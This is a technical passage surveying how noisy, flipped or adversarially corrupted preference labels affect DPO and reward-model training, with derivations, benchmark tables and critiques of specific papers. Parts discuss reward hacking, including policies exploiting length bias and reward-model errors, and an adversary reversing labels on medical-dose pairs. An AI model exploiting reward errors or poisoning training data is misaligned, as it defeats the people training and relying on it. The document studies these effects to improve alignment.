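| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
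| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing the pairs that a majority disputed gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Flipping the same pairs helped only on Anthropic's data, where *RLTHF* also found that flipping suspect labels helped. Yeh and Li attribute this to pairs having problems other than reversed labels. They read 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings or requests to describe products without any product data. Flipping a label can't fix a poor prompt, and some of the disputed labels were already correct.

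This explanation is plausible, but the PKU-SafeRLHF column doesn't fit it well. Removing only the pairs that all six models dispute cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority disputes, including those, raised it to 8.48. It is hard to explain why removing some of the disputed pairs would hurt so much when removing more of them helps. Some of these training runs may have gone badly, and the tables don't show how much repeated runs vary. The reward of 3.18 for flipping is uncertain for the same reason.

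Some of the benefit may also be unrelated to the labels. One of the 13 methods ignores them and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method did best on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, while the majority vote did best only on HelpSteer2. Ties count as successes in these results, so a success rate above one half doesn't establish an improvement.

Majority removal usually helped with other models and losses too. There were exceptions, such as CPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy, where removal lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31. Robust DPO, whose loss corrects for label noise, still gained from cleaning on all four datasets. Without cleaning, it scored below plain DPO on all four.

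The main weakness of the benchmark is that it uses reward models both to clean the labels and to score the resulting policy. The scoring model is separate from the six that vote on the labels, but reward models often learn from similar public data and may share biases, such as a preference for longer or tidily formatted responses. Removing the human labels that conflict with a shared bias would train the policy towards that bias, and the scoring model would then rate the policy higher even if the removed labels were correct.

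GPT-4o both cleaned the data for one method and judged the results, but this overlap gave the method no obvious advantage. Its win-or-tie rate was 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts and report significant agreement, which supports the win rates but not the average rewards. They acknowledge that they can't count the errors each method missed or the good labels it discarded without knowing the correct labels, so they propose a benchmark with partly verified labels.

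## How many more comparisons does noise cost?

A trainer with noisy labels needs more comparisons than one with clean labels, even if they know the flip rate and use the right loss. A correction such as robust DPO's removes the bias from the average update, but each flipped label still cancels a correct one, and only more labels can make up for that. The number of extra labels needed depends on the pair, the model and what the trainer wants to know.

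### The information in one label

Suppose many people label the same pair, and the trainer wants to estimate the margin z that matches their true preference, p = σ(z). Statisticians measure what one label contributes by its Fisher information, I. With n independent labels, the standard error of the best estimate of z is about 1/√(nI), so halving the information doubles the labels needed for the same precision. If a label favours the first output with probability q,

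I = (dq/dz)² / [ q(1 − q) ].

The numerator is large when the recorded share responds strongly to the margin, and the denominator is the variance of a single label. Without flips, q = p and the slope dq/dz is p(1 − p), so the information is simply

I = p(1 − p).

Uniform flips change q to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which multiplies the slope by 1 − 2ε. The information becomes

I = (1 − 2ε)² [ p(1 − p) ]² / [ q(1 − q) ].

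At a tie, p and q both equal one half, and flips multiply the number of labels needed by exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)². The factor is larger for lopsided pairs, because their clean labels nearly all agree and flips add variance as well as flattening the slope. The table shows how many noisy labels are needed to match one clean label.

| True p | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
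| 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.73 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 46 | 134 | 607 |

For example, when p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the information is 0.015, or 17% of its clean value of 0.090. On the wine-stain pair, where p = 0.73, estimating the margin of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 127 clean labels, or about 415 when 20% of labels are flipped.

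The bottom row concerns the size of the margin, and noise matters less if the trainer only wants to know which answer is better. At p = 0.99, one clean label is right 99% of the time, and a majority of 13 labels with 20% flips is just as reliable. Close pairs need the most labels in total. At p = 0.55, a majority vote needs about 270 clean labels to be right 95% of the time, or about 750 with 20% flips.

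No loss function can avoid the need for these extra comparisons on a single pair. Given the right ε, Robust DPO and UDPO already use all the available information, since both convert the recorded share q back into p.

### Why some randomness helps

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at a tie and falls to zero as p approaches 1. A perfectly reliable judge therefore shows which of two answers is better but not by how much, because it prefers the better one whether the gap is small or large. With many answers and many comparisons, the trainer can recover the whole ranking from such a judge, but not the distances between neighbours.

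When a judge is somewhat random, the frequency of minority votes shows how far apart two answers' rewards are. Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability q = σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) and the trainer knows the temperature τ. One label's information about the reward difference is then q(1 − q)/τ². For the wine-stain pair, whose rewards differ by 1, that is 0.20 at τ = 1. It falls to 0.0045 for a more decisive judge at τ = 0.1, and to 0.0099 for a less decisive one at τ = 5. It peaks at 0.44 when τ is about 0.42, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

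Training with a KL penalty requires these distances, and we can estimate them only from randomness that shrinks as the gap grows. Uniform flips are equally common on close and obvious pairs, so they provide no information about distance and always lower I.

### From one pair to a whole policy

A language model learns from many different pairs at once, and Chowdhury and colleagues bound what that costs. They measure a policy's shortfall, the expected reward of the optimal policy minus that of the trained one. For robust DPO, with high probability and up to a constant,

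shortfall ≤ r_max × √κ / [ γβ(1 − 2ε) ] × √(d/n).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of labelled pairs and d is the number of parameters. The coverage factor κ compares how much the answers' features vary under the candidate policies with how much they vary under the starting policy, in the direction where the comparison is worst. It is large when good answers differ from bad ones in ways the starting policy seldom explores. The flatness factor γ is the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the margins the policy is allowed to reach.

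The error in the parameters is roughly the noise in the updates divided by the curvature of the loss. Robust DPO has the same curvature as DPO, but its updates are noisier by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Solving for n gives

n ≥ κd / [ Δ²γ²β²(1 − 2ε)² ]

for a shortfall of at most Δ (with r_max left in the constant), and so robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data. This is the multiplier for a tie, even if the dataset is full of lopsided pairs. The bound has in effect already charged the clean labels for lopsidedness, through γ.

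The number of labels needed, n, grows with 1/γ², which can increase it far more than flips do. If no margin exceeds 1, γ is 0.197, and if margins can reach 5, it is 0.0066, so the second case needs roughly 870 times as many labels as the first. A flip rate of 20% multiplies the number by 2.8. The bound overstates much of the increase from γ because it treats every pair as if it sat on the flattest part of the curve.

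Unless the compared answers vary in every feature direction, the original bound gains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving that term takes 16 times the labels instead of 4. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, removed the term by treating the problem as logistic regression. Their loss replaces each recorded label y (1 if the first answer won, 0 if it lost) with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, a recorded win counts as 1.33 and a recorded loss as −0.33, and the average over flips is exactly p. They also note that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches a known lower bound, so no method can improve on it in the worst case.

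In randomised response, an old survey technique for sensitive questions, each annotator deliberately reverses the label with a fixed probability ε before submitting it, so that nobody else can be sure what any one person preferred. The trainer therefore knows ε, which is rare. A common privacy setting (a privacy parameter of 1) means reversing 27% of the labels, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 4.7.

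Real language models don't satisfy most of the other assumptions. The bound on the shortfall applies to log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. This describes a model in which only the last layer is trained. Chowdhury and colleagues extend the bound on the parameter error to neural networks, but the extended bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. The optimal policy must also lie within the class being trained, true preferences must follow Bradley–Terry, and the starting policy must cover every feature direction.

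Even if all that held, the bound's numerical value would be useless for a large model. With 8 billion trained parameters and 100,000 labels, √(d/n) is about 280, and the bound then permits a shortfall far larger than the largest possible reward. The bound is useful for the ratio it gives between noisy and clean data, which agrees with the calculation for a single pair near a tie. By that ratio, a set of noisy labels is equivalent to about 64% as many clean labels when 10% are flipped, and 16% as many when 30% are flipped. This helps to explain why robust DPO, in the UltraFeedback tests with a known flip rate, undid nearly all the damage at 10% flips but only a third of it at 30%.

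### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li instead follow the policy through a limited number of gradient steps and ask how often it orders a new pair correctly. This approach doesn't require correcting for flipped preferences or training to convergence.

In their model of the data, each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, representing the language model's last-layer representation of it. Half the prompts cluster around one direction and should be answered with y₊ rather than y₋, while the other half cluster around a second direction and should be answered with y₋. A concentration k sets how tight the clusters are. The sphere is a fair approximation for Llama-3.1-8B, where the length of the representations varies by less than 1% and the average cosine similarity between a statement and its cluster's centre is 0.96.

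If the clusters are far enough apart, the theorem guarantees that the share of new pairs in the wrong order is at most a constant times

exp( −dk² / [5(2 + k)] ),

where d is now the dimension of the representation, provided that the flip rate stays below

½ − C × (2 + k)/k × √( log N / N ),

with N the number of labelled examples and C a constant. Below this threshold, the guaranteed error does not depend on the flip rate at all. Turning the condition round, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/[k²(1 − 2ε)²], apart from logarithms. The familiar factor returns because the early updates amount to a vote. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by (1 − 2ε)N on average, the random variation in that majority is of order √N, and the vote is safe when the first is well above the second.

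Concentration matters at least as much as the flip rate. Lowering k from 2 to 1/8 makes the gap between the threshold and one half 8.5 times as wide, and closing it takes about 70 times as much data. In 512 dimensions the exponent is −102 for k = 2 but only −0.75 for k = 1/8, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for k = 1/8, even with clean labels.

Im and Li simulated these settings with a linear model, using 200 to 2,000 examples and 100 repetitions for each flip rate. As the flip rate rose, accuracy stayed high for longer with tight clusters or more examples. With loose clusters, it soon began to fall almost linearly toward 50%. Their tests on language models showed the same difference between well and poorly separated behaviours. The separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the harder behaviour, the distance between the cluster centres was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1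 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned 8B model, and robustness to flips increased in the same order. They suggest measuring this distance before training to decide whether a noise-aware loss is worth using.

The guarantee covers only the order of the answers, so the size of every margin can be wrong. Choosing between two fixed answers is also much easier than writing a good one, so an exponentially small error in choosing is weak evidence about the win rate of generated text.

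### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues produced the best-controlled curves for generated text. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. Every label came from an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, so 0% noise meant no wrong labels. The gold model also scored the results, and they repeated each run 5 to 10 times with different seeds.

Below a noise rate of 30%, another ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise. Training made the model worse only at 50% noise, where the labels are random. Random flips, softened preferences and errors in the reward scores were about equally harmful at the same rate of contradiction. Strengthening the KL penalty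 did not help and sometimes hurt, as one would expect if flips already act like a stronger penalty.

Liang and colleagues got much more worrying results when they flipped labels in TL;DR and in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH). They compared each trained model's output with the starting model's, and the table shows some of the win rates.

| Method and dataset | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
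|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 73.2 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Conservative IPO, TL;DR | 52.9 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 53.2 |
| ROPO, TL;DR | 82.3 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 71.2 |
| DPO, HH | 58.3 | 62.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 59.2 |

On TL;DR, the first 10% of flips cost DPO nearly 15 points and the next 10% cost nothing. An obvious difference from the T5 experiments is the starting point, since these flips come on top of whatever errors the human annotators had made. If the labels already have a flip rate of ε₀ and somebody adds flips at rate a, the combined rate satisfies

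1 − 2ε = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2a).

A dataset with 25% wrong labels and 10% added flips therefore ends up with 30% wrong labels. On the T5 curve, going from 25% to 30% corresponds to a drop of a few points at most, so pre-existing noise can't account for a 15-point drop.

Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. Conservative IPO gained 19 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, and the wrong labels are very unlikely to have caused that gain. With about 4,300 test prompts, sampling error in the judging is under a point, so swings this large must come from the training or its settings, and the table has only one run per cell. In the same group's later experiments on UltraFeedback, which used a larger model, DPO lost 4 points with 20% of labels flipped and 8 points with 40%, which is much closer to the T5 curve.

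The HH row shows no loss. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which they had already fine-tuned on the preferred replies in the same dataset, leaving DPO with little to add. DPO gained only 8 points from the original labels, so it had little gain to lose when some of them were flipped.

These results support a gradual decline at moderate noise rates more than a sudden one. The 15-point drop should be replicated with several seeds before anyone bases plans on it.

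### Why the first flips seem cheap

The effective number of labels, n(1 − 2ε)², falls fastest when ε is small. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% removes 36% of the information in close pairs, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes only the last 4%. Measured performance shows the opposite pattern, falling slowly when ε is small and faster when it is large, which is puzzling at first.

Diminishing returns can reconcile the two. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. Their theory imagines that each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and that a share u of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K can then gain no more than

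s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2uM) } ).

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. Even with perfect labels, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2uM relevant answers, and the largest of m normal draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

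Bradley–Terry noise doesn't change the growth rate. To show this, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once and rank the answers by their share of wins. Each answer is in so many comparisons that the random choices average out, and the loss from picking a slightly inferior winner tends to zero as M grows.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on these labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 new answers. The measured outcome was the highest true reward that this selection reached. In one set of runs, the better answer always won. In another, each label was drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values because of this random sampling, not because labels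 were flipped afterward.

The reward grew roughly as √log M both with and without randomness. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without randomness and 95.1% with it, whereas a curve proportional to √M explained 80.3% and 77.5%. The exact form is less certain than the abstract suggests, since plain log M fits the smallest model's noisy runs slightly better (95.4%), but returns clearly diminish steeply. These percentages measure how well the shape of each curve fits, not how high the reward is, so they don't show how many extra labels the randomness required.

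A rough way to combine the two results is to assume that uniform flips simply reduce M to M(1 − 2ε)², then calculate how much of the growth in √log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons remains.

| Flip rate | Effective comparisons | Share of the growth kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 10% | 192,000 | 94% |
| 20% | 108,000 | 86% |
| 30% | 48,000 | 74% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 52% |
| 45% | 3,000 | 29% |

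Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% removes 6% of the improvement, and raising it from 40% to 45% removes 23%. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern, although their models, data and training method were different. Matching clean performance at a 20% flip rate takes 2.8 times the labels, but a trainer with a large dataset who can't collect the extra labels loses relatively little. The same flip rate does more harm with a small dataset, because performance is still rising steeply with the number of labels.

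### What more labels cannot fix

All of these increases are finite because uniform flips affect every kind of pair at the same rate. Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and changes up to a share α of the labels however it likes. The bound on robust DPO's shortfall then gains a term proportional to √α/γ, which doesn't depend on n, so collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

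More data don't help against an adversary who controls a fixed share of the dataset. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 pairs concern the dose of one medicine, and 73% of fair labels favour the safe answer. An adversary who controls 1% of the dataset can reverse 1,000 of those 1,460 correct labels, which leaves the safe answer with 23%. If the dataset grows tenfold in the same proportions, the adversary can reverse ten times as many labels, and the safe answer is still left with 23%.

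The correction for flips can make such an attack worse. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the unavoidable term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at a flip rate of 0.4, because robust DPO magnifies every recorded label, including the ones the adversary chose. If the corruption comes first, the random flips dilute it along with everything else, and the factor disappears. When the compared answers vary well in every feature direction, the term for policies trained through a reward model is proportional to α instead of √α, so 1% corruption enters as 0.01 instead of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this is the best possible, but suspect that the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) on √α could be reduced to its square root.

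Poor coverage is a more ordinary problem. If every compared answer is a paragraph of prose, a million comparisons won't show whether people would have preferred a table. In the bound, κ becomes infinite when the starting policy never varies some feature that matters. If trainers fit a reward model and have the policy maximise a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward, the data only need to cover the policy they hope to match. Zhou and colleagues point out that DPO has no such safeguard, so its bound requires coverage of every policy in the class. In either case, the remedy is to collect different comparisons.

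The last kind of error comes from the form of the model. DPO's margins around any three answers must sum to zero, so DPO cannot exactly fit preferences that run in a circle, whose log-odds don't sum to zero. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch with triangle-curl, the average of the squared sum of log-odds around random triples from the comparison data.

They prove that, even with unlimited labels and a large enough network, DPO's average loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by up to 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. Their bound for finite data has separate terms for the network's limited capacity, the curl and the sample, and more labels shrink only the sample term.

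Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, and the three answers are equally common in the data. Each preference has log-odds of 0.69, and the three add up to 2.08, which gives a triangle-curl of 0.96. By symmetry, DPO does best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. The excess loss is 0.038, between the theoretical limits of 0.018 and 0.040. Although this loss is small, the policy has learned none of the three preferences.

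A loss that corrects for uniform flips removes the small mismatch they create (0.15 in the log-odds for rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a flip rate of 0.2), but it can't remove a real cycle in the preferences. Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. Three equal groups of annotators who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB produce exactly the two-thirds majorities in the example, and more labels from the same groups would only make the estimates of those majorities more precise.

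## Does a reward model filter noise or pass it on?

A reward model averages over many labels, which removes some of the labeling errors before the policy learns from its scores. Any errors that remain become part of the score that the policy is trained to raise.

### Ten pairs and two flips

Suppose an annotator compares a right answer with a wrong one of the same length for each of ten simple factual questions, and clicks the wrong button on two random pairs. A reward model that can only tell whether an answer is right learns one number, the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. With eight correct labels and two wrong ones, that gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model therefore ranks the right answer first on all ten pairs, including the two with wrong labels.

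A reward model filters some random noise by pooling labels. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, at least half the labels in a group of ten will be wrong only about 3% of the time. DPO also pools labels to some extent, because similar pairs share the policy's parameters. A reward model has the extra benefit of scoring answers that nobody has labelled. The policy can write thousands of new answers and learn from their scores, so ten labels can support far more than ten updates. Random flips still shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse answers, but a corrected loss can undo that, as robust PPO mostly did in the film-review test.

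Now suppose the two wrong labels have a common cause. In those two pairs the wrong answer is 300 words longer, and the annotator mistakes length for thoroughness. The labels still split eight to two, but a reward model that also measures length can fit all ten. For example, it could give 3 points for a right answer and 2 points for every extra hundred words. The right answer wins by 3 points on eight pairs, and the long wrong answer wins by 6 points to 3 on the other two. The model assigns every recorded label a probability of 0.95, so none of them looks like an error, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern.

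In this example, the reference policy gives a short right answer 99% of the time and a long wrong one 1% of the time. The table shows how often the best KL-penalised policy gives the wrong answer under each reward model.

| β | Wrong answers after random flips | Wrong answers after flips caused by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.004% | 99.9% |

Lowering β helps in the first case but is disastrous in the second. An accuracy test would barely reveal this, because the second reward model misorders only about 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy. The policy can also go beyond 300 words, and a wrong answer with 1,000 extra words would score 20 points even though nobody has ever compared such an answer with another.

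### Robots trained on a few hundred labels

Reward models were a natural choice for control tasks, where labels are very scarce and each one covers a whole clip of movement. The reward model scores every step, and the sum of these scores over a clip serves as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. An action that appears repeatedly in preferred clips gets a high score, so the model turns a few labels on whole clips into a reward for every step.

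*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) made this approach widely known. About 700 comparisons were enough to train simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward did. The paper models label noise as a 10% chance that the annotator responds at random, which amounts to a 5% flip rate because half of random responses are right by chance. The predicted probability of any label therefore never falls below 0.05, so one careless click on an obvious pair cannot distort the rewards very much.

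B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, replaced people with scripted teachers that make known kinds of mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two of them, a stochastic teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry model and a mistaken teacher that always starts from the correct label for the better clip but reverses 10% or 15% of its labels at random. According to *TREND* (2025), earlier work found that corrupting even 10% of labels can substantially impair learning.

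RIME, a later method, filters out suspect labels with a denoising discriminator and uses a warm start to limit the damage from early filtering mistakes. It was designed for errors that occur at random, but Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with errors that depend on what the teacher sees. Following RIME's set-up, they allowed 1,000 queries for two simulated robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, and 4,000 for the harder Quadruped. They corrupted 10–40% of the labels and ran each experiment five times.

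In some of these settings, RIME performed much worse than it did with uniform noise. Methods with no filter outperformed it in most settings. Filtering can fail, for example, when the noise reverses the labels on the pairs for which the reward model predicts the smallest difference in reward, as one of the noise types does. If the predicted difference is 0.1, the logistic loss is 0.74 on a reversed label and 0.64 on a correct one, so it is nearly the same for both. At a difference of 3, the losses are 3.05 and 0.05.

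However, errors that depend on features are not always harder to handle. At a 10% flip rate, RIME did slightly better on Walker when Li and colleagues tied the flips to the size of the robot's joint torques than when the flips were uniform, and this advantage grew at higher rates.

Two successors to RIME use other information. *TREND* has three reward models teach one another and adds a few expert demonstrations, which do not depend on the labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) summarises the whole set of preferred clips instead of fitting individual pairs, and rewards each step for its similarity to that summary, so one mislabelled clip has limited influence. Its results were fairly steady across noise rates, but every method in the comparison got worse when 40% of the labels were wrong.

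### Making a reward model rely on fewer features

For language models, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to stop the reward model from using incidental features such as length. Their model, BNRM, first describes each answer by 1,024 numbers θ_k, none of them negative. A second set of numbers Φ_k, shared by all answers, says how much each feature is worth, and the reward is

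r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … .

A penalty pushes most of these numbers toward zero. If a feature misleads the model on many pairs, training can shrink its Φ_k to almost zero, which nearly removes the feature from every answer's score. BNRM also learns a distribution for each number and draws a new sample at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise one odd label. The loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs, plus the penalty.

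Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixed preference dataset, with and without flipping 25% of the labels. The table gives the share of test pairs each reward model ordered correctly. RewardBench is a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training pairs and test | Ordinary, no flips | Ordinary, 25% flipped | BNRM, no flips | BNRM, 25% flipped |
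|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| 400,000, Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| 40,000, RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| 400,000, RewardBench | 68.2 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 |

BNRM is more accurate in every comparison, but the table gives little evidence that it tolerates flips better. On Unified-Feedback both models lost between two and three points, and on RewardBench BNRM lost more than the ordinary model. It seems to be a better reward model in general, perhaps because it overfits less. That would also fit another result on RewardBench, where BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched the ordinary model trained on 20,000. Its advantage may be larger at 40% flips, where Duan and colleagues report gains of up to 16.7%.

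The ordinary model's results also show the effect of pooling. Trained on 400,000 pairs with a quarter of the labels flipped, it did slightly better than when trained on 40,000 unflipped pairs. Flipping 25% of the labels cuts their effective number to about a quarter, or 100,000, which is still more than 40,000, so the larger set would be expected to give better results.

The evidence on shared errors is more troubling. On RM-Bench's hard subset, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the ordinary reward model picked the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below chance. Its scores had a correlation of 0.488 with answer length. BNRM cut that correlation to 0.123 but raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, so other misleading cues, such as formatting, evidently remained.

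The policy experiments do not test the effect of label noise, because Duan and colleagues used a BNRM trained without added label flips. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and scored them on eight benchmarks. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the scores in its table give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia test, where the score rose from 33% to 72%. GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy's answers on 50% of prompts and the starting model's on 22%. Two human experts, judging 50 pairs, preferred the policy's answers 51% to 31%. These comparisons show that PPO with BNRM improved the model, though an ordinary reward model might have improved it too.

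A more relevant test used reward models to select the best of many sampled answers. As selection became stronger, the ordinary reward model's choices diverged from those of a separate "gold" reward model, while BNRM's stayed close to them.

### Checking a few labels carefully

In the example with long wrong answers, reweighting cannot reveal the problem, because length explains every label. Carefully checking the two longest answers would reveal it. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) uses a small set of verified labels in this way to estimate how unreliable the others are.

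Their labels are verdicts on single responses, good or bad, not choices between two. Each response x has two error rates. One, μ(x), is the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and the other, ν(x), is the chance that a bad response gets a good one. With r = 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the corrected label is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

This is the same correction that Zhou and colleagues use for uniform flips, except that each type of error has its own rate. If μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a "good" label counts as 1.17 and a "bad" label as −0.5, and the errors again cancel on average.

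A small network predicts the two rates for every response. To train it, CleanRM corrects the noisy labels with the predicted rates and matches the results to verified examples. The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs up two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the mismatch is small if the two texts are similar and their labels agree. If the corrected labels for one kind of response keep disagreeing with the verified labels on similar texts, training changes the network's predicted rates. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected in the same way as robust DPO's, but with separate rates for each response. This loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the predicted rates are right.

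Pan and colleagues kept verified labels for 5% of the training data and flipped some of the other labels, at rates that varied with another reward model's score for each response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, they then used six of the reward models to train two policies. They trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the true test labels that the reward model explains. Safety is the share of responses that a language-model judge rated safe, averaged over three sets of adversarial prompts.

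| Reward model | Verified labels? | R² | Safety, Qwen3-8B | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 0.652 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| FasTEN | yes | 0.733 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| NDX | no | 0.757 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.769 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| TrainRef | yes | 0.771 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.803 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

For both policies here, the more accurate the reward model was, as measured by R², the safer the resulting policy. Verified labels alone were not enough, since FasTEN had them and did worse than two methods without them. Separate error rates mattered a great deal. When Pan and colleagues gave CleanRM a single rate for all responses, its R² fell to 0.689, not far above the uncorrected model's. On HelpSteer it fell from 0.343 to 0.100.

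The policy test was lenient, though. Training lasted only 20 updates to avoid over-optimisation, so the policies had little time to exploit any remaining errors. The judge also counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have earned a perfect score. Nobody measured how helpful the policies were after training. The method would also need changes to handle pairwise labels, and Pan and colleagues leave those changes to future work.

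SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues' earlier paper on optimal transport, is meant to work without verified labels. It matches the reward model's predictions to the noisy labels but can leave a share of them unmatched, those that clash most with the labels on similar texts. The policy improved less in that paper, which used different flips and older models. The HarmBench safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 for LLaMA2-7B. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the errors resemble a systematic pattern, as the two labels caused by length do.

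### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and ran their comparisons on an early version with 16 million. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model beyond one trained on a small seed set. When they curated the same kind of data first, performance kept rising as they added more, and a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times as large. This suggests that errors in public preference data are not mostly random, because random errors would average out in a large enough dataset.

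Uniform label flips probably do not explain the flat curve. Even at a flip rate of 40%, 12 million labels carry roughly as much information as 480,000 clean ones, which is more than the 290,000 that worked so well. Shared biases, repeated content and poor coverage are more likely causes, and averaging does not fix any of them.

The curation had two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, people checked labels with search engines, code execution and other tools. Language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. A reward model was trained on the results, and the next round concentrated on pairs similar to those where it still disagreed with the human labels. The second stage needed no people. One filter in this stage kept a pair only if the label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data and also with either the language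 models or the best reward model so far.

In a single round of the first stage, Liu and colleagues found that filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test of human labelling, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points to a seed score of 71.0. When labellers also had notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol and its tools it was 3.2. Human labelling therefore helped mainly when the labellers could check the facts.

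Reversing the labels on discarded pairs also helped at every stage, but in Yeh and Li's cleaning benchmark, reversal mostly did worse than removal. Guidance from verified labels may explain the difference, since it gives better evidence that a label is backwards.

Curation also seems to have removed much of the bias towards style. On RM-Bench's hard subset, the new 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, against 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. Part of that gain could come from the larger dataset, but adding more data without curation had brought no such benefit.

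### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still train a policy poorly. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising accuracy on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks. One reason a high score may not carry over to training is that a benchmark's answers are fixed, while the policy keeps producing new ones and moves towards those the reward model overrates.

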